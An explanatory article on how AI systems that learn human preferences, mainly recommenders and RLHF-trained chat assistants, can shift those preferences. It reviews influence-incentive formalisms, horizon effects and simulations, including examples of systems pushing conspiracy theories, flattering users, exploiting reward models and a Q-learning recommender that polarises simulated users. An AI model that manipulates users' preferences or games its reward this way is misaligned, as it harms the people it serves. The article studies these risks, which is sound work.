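# Feedback loops between AI systems that learn human preferences and the preferences they shape

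## How a system that learns what people want can change what they want

Many AI systems infer what they should aim at from human behaviour or feedback, which researchers call value learning. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video, song or post on a platform, learns what users want from what they click and how long they stay. A chatbot learns from people who rate its answers. Each system then acts on what it has inferred, often affecting the same people whose behaviour it will learn from next. If a month of recommendations changes what someone likes, the behaviour the system learns from next is partly a result of its own recommendations.

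A preference here is what a person would choose or rate higher at a given time. The word is often used more broadly. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that researchers also use it for beliefs about the world and for passing moods.

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. The system observes choices: clicks, watch time, ratings, replies.
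2. It fits a model that predicts what the person will choose or rate highly.
3. It acts on the model, showing or saying whatever the model scores best.
4. The person reacts, and may change. The next choice comes from the person as the action left them, and the loop returns to step 1.

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe this cycle for the recommenders on large platforms. They acknowledge that librarians, friends and television advertisements always influenced choices too, but recommenders add reach, personal tailoring, a detailed record of every suggestion and response, and fast retraining. The platforms mostly keep that record to themselves, which makes the loop hard to study from outside. The data available to researchers typically show what users chose, but not what the platform had recommended just before or how often it retrained its model.

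### The loop in a video feed

Suppose a user mostly watches cooking videos on a platform that optimises engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks or watch time. The platform's software fits a model to her history. One well-known method, matrix factorisation, arranges ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, then fills the blanks from patterns in the known cells. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that this method assumes the table does not change over time. The feed then shows her a few videos about feuds between restaurant owners. She watches some and gets more, and a month later she is looking for feuds herself.

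The table records this only as stronger evidence that she likes feuds. Ashton and Franklin list the possible explanations: the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A click log alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Nothing in the story so far requires that the training goal reward the change. It may be a pure side effect. Whether changing her pays depends partly on the horizon, the number of future steps of reward that a system is trained to maximise. With horizon *H*, training looks for the policy (the rule for choosing what to show) with the highest expected total

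r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍H−1₎

where r₍t₎ is the reward at step *t*, say minutes watched. A myopic system has *H* = 1 and counts only the next step.

In an invented example, each cooking video holds the user for six minutes. The first feud video holds her for only two, but it gives her a taste for the genre, and every later one holds her for ten. A myopic system, which counts only the next video, compares six minutes with two and shows cooking. A system that counts the next three videos compares 18 minutes with 22 and shows feuds. If her taste had not changed, three feud videos would have held her for only six minutes, so the advantage comes entirely from changing her taste. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) state more generally, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, that training over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift preferences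 so that they are easier to satisfy. A myopic system can also change her taste, but its training doesn't reward it for what she watches later.

### The loop in a chat assistant

Chat assistants learn largely from people's judgements about which answers are better. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then use these comparisons to train a reward model, a function that scores any answer by predicting how much people will like it. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

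The usual way to fit the reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make people's actual comparisons most probable. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the formula treats each comparison as a noisy reading of a difference in quality that already exists.

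The feedback loop is weak when hired workers rate the system's responses, because they are not the users who chat with it. The loop is stronger when a developer trains on users' own ratings or keeps a separate model of each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that models each user separately might gradually move users toward commercially or politically valuable preferences. The paper calls this "preference laundering", since the system's own objective then appears to be the user's wish.

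*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all four steps with a thought experiment. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health leads to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, she goes back to fast food, and she is truly content. Her later feedback supports this policy, though she might have found the outcome horrifying when she made her first request.

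Fixing the model of a person's preferences at the start may not help. In a second example from the same paper, a therapy chatbot learns a reward model from Charlie's current preferences and is then trained to maximize reward under that fixed model. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the reward model is learned, the chatbot will probably keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

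### The assumption that preferences hold still

Alice's assistant and Charlie's chatbot have the same flaw as the video feed, which is that the method treats the person as fixed at step 2. According to Carroll and colleagues, existing techniques for aligning AI with human wishes generally do this by modelling preferences as one static reward function. The idea has roots in economics, where a "revealed preference" is one that an observer infers from a person's choices and a "stated preference" is one that the person reports when asked. Both terms suggest that the preference existed before the person chose or answered.

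Ghafouri and colleagues divide the RLHF version of this assumption into three parts: that each person has a preference about the answer, that the comparison task captures it, and that combining the verdicts of people who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers had already challenged the third part, arguing that people may disagree because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the first two, though they accept that stable preferences probably do lie behind the choice when one answer is clearly better. The assumption is weakest for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, and developers increasingly ask raters such questions.

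Psychologists have long had evidence against the idea that people's preferences already exist before anyone asks about them. Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiments showed that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are the same fact. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys these experiments along with many similar findings. In related experiments, people chose A over B directly but gave B the higher value when asked to put a number on each. If their preferences had already existed, the wording and form of the question should not have mattered so much.

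Wu tested how firmly people hold the judgements that RLHF collects. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and chose one from each pair. On one trial in five, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they were asked to explain why they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

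The test was hard because the text was unfamiliar and participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some may have noticed the swap without saying so. The experiment shows that participants held their own verdicts only weakly, but it does not by itself show that they formed lasting new preferences. However, Wu cites earlier studies in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and covertly reversed political answers shifted voting intentions.

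The damage can be large and hard for someone building a reward model to see. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on whose answers were kept, though this doesn't show which verdicts were right. Wu found that randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality checks would catch.

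### Does choosing something make people want it more?

Framing effects could be mere noise in step 1 of the loop. A stronger possibility is that choosing changes what a person likes, so that a click strengthens the preference it seems to record. The classic evidence is the free-choice experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall.

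*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argued that this spread in ratings between chosen and rejected items could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains why. Ratings are noisy, so a person may like one album more than another even if she gives both a 7. She will tend to choose the one she likes more, and that album will tend to score higher on the second rating because she already preferred it. Izuma and Murayama simulated this process 10,000 times, keeping true preferences fixed, and got the same spread.

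Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the mathematical proof behind Chen and Risen's criticism does not hold in general, and pointed out that the spread also appears in designs that should be free of the problem. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that corrected for the problem, where the effect remains at a small to moderate size. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that publication bias explained it. An earlier pooled estimate by Izuma and Murayama was 0.26.

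Not every study finds this effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a preregistered experiment with lotteries for real money. They first paired each target lottery with one that was plainly better or worse, which determined in advance whether a sensible participant would choose or reject the target. Then they offered the target against a new lottery eight times. Among the 586 participants analysed, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times, which is practically no difference. However, the first-stage choices involved no real trade-off, so the result doesn't contradict the pooled studies, which asked people to choose between things they liked about equally.

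Kanwal and Tran read the literature as showing that choosing changes preferences mostly where they were weak or uncertain to begin with. Such preferences are common for what people scroll past in a feed, and much less common for choices involving money and stated odds. None of these experiments measured the cumulative effect of thousands of small choices over months, which requires studies of real users.

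### Information, changed wants and manipulation

Discussions of this subject often confuse influence on what people choose, what they believe and what they want. Suppose an assistant tells Alice that her morning smoothie contains more sugar than a can of cola, and she stops ordering it. Her belief about the smoothie and her choice have changed, but she still wants to be healthy. By contrast, someone who finds, after a winter of cooking videos, that she loves to cook has a new want, and she may be very glad of it.

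Whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works, not on whether it changes what a person wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the harm as the subversion of a person's reasoning. An honest argument can therefore change what someone cares about without manipulating them, and a guilt trip can manipulate someone into doing something they still don't want to do.

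Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. Everyday usage supports this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* counts continual nagging and threats to sulk or withdraw a friendship as manipulation, and none of these is secret. The entry also lists making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice, a tactic that an AI assistant is unusually well placed to use.

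The formal models mostly don't make these distinctions. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework, one variable represents a person's "cognitive state", which is anything that affects how they evaluate what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This keeps the mathematics general, but a method that detects shifts in that variable will flag the warning about the smoothie as readily as a campaign to make Alice distrust her doctor. Deciding which shifts are acceptable requires a separate standard.

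### Russell's argument about predictable users

The best-known statement of this worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which discusses the algorithms that select content on social media. Designers typically build them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. Russell argued that an algorithm can do this better by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable than by showing them what they already like, because a predictable user can be shown items she is likely to click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm gains by moving users toward the extremes. He named the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

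Click-through rises when a user is very likely to click on some available item. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but never clicks. The argument therefore holds only if extremists have more items they are very likely to click on than centrists do. The system must also be able to change people's preferences, and its training goal must give credit for clicks that come after the change.

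Russell offered the passage as an argument, without data. His later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is more cautious about the political part, saying that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. Finding extreme content in a feed would not show that the system had learned to change users' views, because a myopic system, which optimises only for immediate clicks, would also show such content if it gets clicks today. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the training goal rewards changing people, which can be checked by analysing the goal before the system is run.

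## Checking whether the training goal rewards changing people

A developer can check a training goal on paper before building the system. The analysis usually starts with a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. Because an MDP has only one reward function, it can't naturally represent a user who would rate the same video differently in March than in January.

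Carroll and colleagues extended the model in 2024 to cover such users. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world outside the person, such as which videos are available.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. A single one is θ (theta).
- *A*, the actions open to the system.
- *T*(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that action aₜ, taken at step *t*, leads to world state sₜ₊₁ and cognitive state θₜ₊₁.
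- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), a separate reward function for each θ.

An action can now change the person's preferences, θ, as well as the world, so the same event can score differently before and after the change. In the cooking example from the previous section, the user watches a feud video for two minutes under her original θ and for ten under her later one.

Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available method for learning rewards would produce if run on the person in state θ, which ties θ to something a developer could measure. R_θ therefore includes the method's mistakes. For example, if the method treats every click as a sign of liking, R_θ will include a liking for clickbait. Kanwal and Tran also criticise the framework for ignoring the idea that values come in layers. The model represents both a craving and a lifelong commitment through the same θ.

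θ can be treated as one more part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP once someone has decided how to score a whole history. But if the January user and the March user disagree about a video, the developer must still choose whose score counts, and the rewritten model makes it easy to choose without noticing.

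### Influence and influence incentives

People change without any help from AI, so the model needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, written π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The person's θ may still move under this policy, because she gets older, talks to friends or tires of cooking. A policy π influences her if it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ might take:

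P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

A training goal creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for the goal influences the person in this sense.

The word "every" matters when policies tie. With a horizon of two, two cooking videos keep the user watching for 12 minutes, and so do two feud videos (2 + 10). One of the best policies leaves her taste unchanged, so there is no influence incentive, although training might still produce the policy that shows feuds. With a horizon of three, showing feuds is the only best policy, so there is an influence incentive.

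The definition also covers side effects. Suppose a developer rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to shift someone's preferences, this goal creates an influence incentive even though it has nothing to do with people. Earlier work used a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which requires that controlling the person's preferences would itself help the system score better. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably harmless. Someone applying it should expect to flag more training goals, including some where the system gains nothing from the change in preferences.

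The inaction policy is hard to choose because a feed has to show something. Studies of whether platforms amplify certain content most often use a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline. Others have used random recommendations, a different recommender or no platform at all. The same feed could count as influential compared with one baseline but not another, so reports of an influence incentive should name the baseline. An incentive also doesn't prove harm. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

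### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in Carroll and colleagues concerns a man called Bob. At each step an AI system can push conspiracy theories on him or do nothing. A push makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His scores for the two actions depend on his outlook at the time:

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System pushes conspiracies |
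|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developer adds up the scores that Bob would give at each step, using his outlook at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , for *H* steps in all

The first push earns −100, because the original Bob hates it. Each later push earns 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. Always pushing therefore earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), which simplifies to 100(*H* − 2), while doing nothing earns 10*H*.

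| Horizon *H* | Total for doing nothing | Total for always pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Pushing is the better plan when *H* exceeds 2, and mixed plans do no better. Waiting a step before the first push replaces a gain of 100 with a gain of 10, and stopping partway brings an immediate loss of 100 because Bob, once changed, objects to being left alone. Every optimal policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly objected at the start.

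A defender of the objective could accept this result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob ends up far more satisfied, so perhaps the system should change him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes satisfaction adds up over time and that 100 points from the new Bob are worth the same as 100 from the old one. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The defender might then say that if the original Bob minded so much, he should have given the push a score far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But the new Bob could inflate his scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

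The real-time objective can also reward a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. In another example from the paper, a user in her original state scores inaction at 5 and a push at 0. In her changed state, she scores inaction at 25 and a push at 20. She prefers inaction in both states. Doing nothing for three steps earns a total of 15, while pushing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Pushing earns more because the changed user gives everything a higher score.

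### Why recommenders end up with this goal

Developers rarely choose the real-time objective on purpose. When they train a recommender with reinforcement learning, which searches for a policy that maximises total reward over many steps, they generally use engagement at each step as the reward. A click on the fiftieth video reflects the user's preferences after 49 recommendations, so the system is scored by her current preferences. This holds whether the developer trains on logs of past behaviour or against simulated users fitted to those logs. To do well, the system has to learn how users respond over time, including how their preferences change.

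The formula matches a real recommender only under simplifying assumptions. The system's record of a user must be enough to reveal her current θ. Users in the same state must change in the same way, and training must cover the range of people the system will later serve. No platform meets these conditions exactly. When they fail, the scores mix together different people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues expect this to make matters worse, since such a mix is unlikely to balance a person's earlier and later preferences correctly by accident.

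Chat assistants have mostly been trained over shorter horizons. Standard RLHF generally trains the model only on the score of its next reply. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues described a longer version, in which the user rates every reply and the developer trains the model on the conversation's total, but they did not know of this being common practice. *UserRL* (2025) described agents trained in environments that score every turn of an interaction. One option also credits each turn with the rewards of later turns, at a discount.

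Whether a longer horizon gives such an agent a reason to change people depends on what each turn's score measures. If the score measures how pleased the user is, the agent can raise every later score by making the user easier to please. The user's state of mind makes little difference to the total if the score instead measures something like whether the agent found the right flight.

### When long horizons make influence optimal

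Bob's scores are made up, so the example proves only that the problem can occur. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues gives a general condition under which it must. The theorem applies to a finite model that meets four requirements:

- The person has only two possible cognitive states, original and changed.
- Every action has a certain outcome, with no role for chance.
- The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a state that it can reach.
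- Once changed, the person never changes back.

Write r̄ for the average reward per step over an endless run, scored at each step by the person's preferences at that step. Suppose some policy earns a higher average from the changed person than any policy could earn by leaving the person unchanged:

r̄(best policy after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes it) > ε, for some ε above zero

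Then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every horizon beyond some length. The proof works because changing the person causes a fixed, one-time loss, while the advantage of having changed them accumulates at every later step and eventually exceeds that loss.

Changing a user's taste can increase total watch time even if the new taste adds only a few seconds per video. The cooking fan watches her first feud video for only two minutes, compared with six for a cooking video. If she watched each later feud video for 6.1 minutes instead of ten, changing her taste would still produce more total watch time over any horizon of at least 42 videos, provided that the new taste never faded. A heavy user can get through 42 short videos in an evening.

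Russell's argument about political extremes depends on the same inequality, with clicks per step as the reward. A platform could check its logs for a difference in click rates between extremists and centrists, but existing extremists may click differently from former centrists whom a feed has made extreme.

The theorem's requirements exclude Bob, who returns to his original outlook whenever the system does nothing. They also exclude people whose tastes fade, who change partly by chance, or who might change in several different ways, and that covers most users of most platforms. The theorem doesn't establish whether the training goal rewards influencing people in these cases. It may, as it does with Bob, but a developer would have to work out the totals for each case.

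Discounting is another exception, because the theorem assumes that rewards at every step have full weight. Many developers instead multiply a reward *k* steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count less. With 6.1-minute feud videos and an endless run, changing the user increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.976. At 0.95 it never does, however long she stays. With ten-minute feud videos the threshold falls to 0.5, so only severe discounting would protect her.

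### What a longer or shorter horizon changes

Researchers had disagreed about whether to shorten the horizon. Some advised keeping systems myopic so that they would have no incentive to change people. Others had found influence incentives in systems with a horizon of one step, or suggested lengthening the horizon to remove certain incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the horizon affects influence in three ways.

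The length of the training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can discover. If it takes twenty steps to wear down someone's resistance, a system trained over ten steps can never carry out the whole plan during training. The horizon also affects whether influence increases total reward, since time spent changing a person usually earns less at first, and a short horizon may end before the gains arrive. It also determines whether the total includes damage that the influence does later.

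One of the paper's numerical examples shows all three effects. Leaving a person alone earns a reward of 1 per step. The influencing plan loses 10 at each of the first two steps, and the person changes only at the end of the second. The reward is then 9 at the third step and falls by 1 at each step after that.

| Horizon *H* | Total for leaving alone | Total for influencing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
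| 1 | 1 | – | Influence is impossible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Influence is possible but does not pay |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Influence still does not pay |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence pays |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Influence no longer pays |

A developer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence people at either, and could easily assume there was none in between. The paper also constructs a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though its authors don't expect to see this in practice. In most real cases, whether influence is optimal should stop changing as the horizon grows, but it is still worth testing several horizons.

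### Clickbait and other influence that pays at once

Shortening the horizon to a single step does not remove every incentive to influence users. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a clickbait headline gets more engagement today than an honest one, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the feed, and she engages less afterwards.

Suppose a trusting user gives a news story 5 points and a clickbait story 8, but gives every story 1 point once clickbait has disappointed her. A system with a horizon of one step shows her clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A system that looks two steps ahead shows her news first, because two news stories earn 10 points, while starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9.

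The system's behavior depends on how it uses its horizon. If it makes a new two-step plan before each choice, it always picks news. If training covers a session of fixed length, the best plan is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes after the session ends and doesn't reduce the system's reward. A developer who trains on fixed sessions should therefore look closely at how they end.

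The result also depends on the baseline, which is the behavior that counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues treat the news feed as inaction because a site ranking posts by upvotes would show news by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a system that switched to honest headlines would count as the one influencing its users.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the attempt succeeded. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) supports the reasoning behind it with a model in which dissatisfied users may leave. In that model, the content with the highest immediate reward is not always the content that best keeps people coming back. But a longer horizon helps only if the damage eventually lowers the reward. When the reward is watch time, a disappointed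 user who closes the app lowers it, but a user who stays up watching until three every night may raise it. Carroll and colleagues warn that lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait could allow a system to discover addiction-building strategies that take too many steps for a myopic system to find.

Like clickbait, flattery from a chat assistant is rewarded within a single step. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, argues that training on short-term preferences reinforces whatever feels supportive in the moment, often agreement and validation, even when the user ends up worse off.

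Training over several turns does not by itself make a chatbot's goal safe. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model to talk with a simulated patient, with up to four replies per conversation. The model exploited weaknesses in its reward model, for example by stacking several questions into one reply, and some of these tricks had also appeared in single-turn training. Exploiting the reward model is different from changing the patient, but the result shows that adding turns does not remove the reward model's errors.

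### Systems that only look myopic

A developer may believe that a system is myopic even though its training goal depends on what happens well after each choice. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, as a myopic system does, but the predicted watch time depended on everything that happened later in the session, including how the user reacted to later recommendations.

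Carroll and colleagues prove that a platform that retrains regularly will converge on the same policy that explicit long-horizon training would find, if its predictions become accurate enough. The system shows whatever it predicts will bring the most watch time over the session. The platform then records what happens, updates the predictions and repeats the process. Each round is a step of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating how well a policy does and improving it. Carroll and colleagues had heard from practitioners who knew about this convergence, but had seen no published proof.

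They advise treating the longest period covered by any metric in the goal as the system's true horizon. A feed that picks one post at a time to maximise the chance that a user is still active in 90 days has a horizon of 90 days. Real systems may fall short of that horizon because long-term predictions are noisy, user behaviour shifts, and platforms filter and reorder the results to add variety. Nobody had measured how much these complications reduce a system's ability to influence people.

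### From a goal to a trained system

All these calculations assume that the developer knows how people change and how they would score every action in each state. Carroll and colleagues make the same assumption throughout. In practice, a developer has to estimate both from data, and small differences in the estimates can change the answer. If later feud videos held the user for 5.9 minutes instead of 6.1, the training goal would not reward changing her taste at any horizon.

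Even a correct calculation describes only the best policies for the goal, and training may not find them. A recommender might never try the sequence of videos that would change a user, or its data might contain too few users who changed. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) distinguishes whether a system could learn to raise its score by changing users from whether the trained system does so. As of 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning learn to influence users in harmful, long-term ways.

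A goal with no influence incentive can still produce a system that changes people, because training may find a policy that is good but not optimal. It may also choose the policy that changes people when two policies score equally, as with the two cooking videos and the two feud videos.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* proposes a test for whether a trained recommender exploits its users' capacity to change. The test compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want next. If the two policies choose different actions in any situation, the system is exploiting its influence. No one can run this comparison on real users, because their tastes can't be held fixed, but a developer can run it in a simulation by switching the effect off.

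## Testing recommender systems in simulation

Researchers turned to simulation first, partly because platforms are secretive and partly because even a platform can observe only clicks, not the preferences behind them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* that a trial on real users over many rounds of retraining is hard to control or repeat, because the algorithms under test keep changing the conditions that produce the next round of feedback. In a simulation the user is a short program, so the experimenter knows the user's preferences at every step and can rerun the same simulated month.

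### How a change of training method can reveal a hidden incentive

Machine-learning methods usually assume that a system's outputs don't affect the data it will see next. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied what happens when this assumption fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. A recommender can cause this shift by changing what a user clicks on or who uses the platform. For example, a recommender that drives away people whose clicks are hard to predict will be left with more predictable users, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

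An incentive for such a shift exists whenever causing the shift would raise the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the system to act on it, no matter how long training lasted. Making a recommender myopic is one way to hide the incentive. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a seemingly harmless change in the training method could reveal it again.

Their "unit test" is a game so small that any learner able to find the incentive should find it. At each step the learner cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and on its own previous one:

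| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore settles at −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The experimenters trained the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect, and cooperating counts as a failure. Cooperating corresponds to a recommender giving up a click now to make the user easier to get clicks from later.

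Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards had not changed. Copying depends on the learners' latest scores, and a learner that has been cooperating for a while scores 0, while one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so cooperators tend to spread.

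Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can fail even without a tuning procedure around it. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Its consecutive choices usually match, so its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from steps that followed cooperation, which bring higher rewards. This result is more fragile, because it appeared only when the experimenters gave the learner a particular starting point. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

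These results suggest that a developer working out a system's true horizon should consider how its versions are selected as well as the metrics in its training goal. A team that trains a myopic recommender but keeps the version with the best monthly engagement may be selecting for influence on users that takes a month to raise engagement.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues next built a crude news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever a user of type *x* sees an article of type *y* in the top position, two quantities change:

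- loyalty(*x*) rises by 0.03 × interest(*x*, *y*)
- interest(*x*, *y*) rises by 0.003, after which the program rescales that user type's interests so that their overall size stays the same

User types with higher loyalty visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article the visitor will click. The experiment ran 20 of these networks side by side, with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times.

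Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed both the audience and its interests faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. In a typical run, one type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy might itself cause more drift, so the experimenters also compared networks with the same accuracy. Networks from population-based training still caused more drift above 60% accuracy but less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could use the incentive.

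As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to the next learner in that environment, so the first learner no longer benefits from the sacrifice. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level, except in populations of ten with copying at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

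Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, failed on the simulated news site. The audiences in the different copies drifted apart, so each learner kept being moved to users who needed different predictions. Swapping slowed learning when used without population-based training, and had no clear effect on the drift when used with it. Real audiences also differ, so a platform that rotated its recommenders between groups of users would probably have the same problem.

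### A recommender that polarised its users

The learners on the news site were much simpler than the reinforcement learning recommenders that platforms had begun to adopt. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, looked at that newer design. They drew it as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each decision to the things it affects and on to the reward. One route through the graph is the intended one, from a recommendation to the user's recorded clicks to the reward. Another runs through her opinions:

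recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

The graph has to represent opinions separately from clicks because the click record doesn't determine them. Two students may have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. They will respond differently to an article about national politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users to find out whether a recommender would take the second route. Each user had a set probability of clicking on posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The centrist clicked on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others. The other three were a moderate left-wing user and two right-wing users who mirrored the left-wing ones. The recommender showed each user 30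 posts and earned one point per click.

Another rule made polarisation possible. Whenever a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, the program multiplied her probability of clicking on her own side's posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, capping the probability at 75%. The rule simplifies a finding from field studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan.

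A recommender trained by Q-learning went through three phases with the left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and their responses showed which kind of user they were. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them mainly left-wing posts, and by then they had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed the centrist, whom the rule could not polarise, posts that matched her initial preferences.

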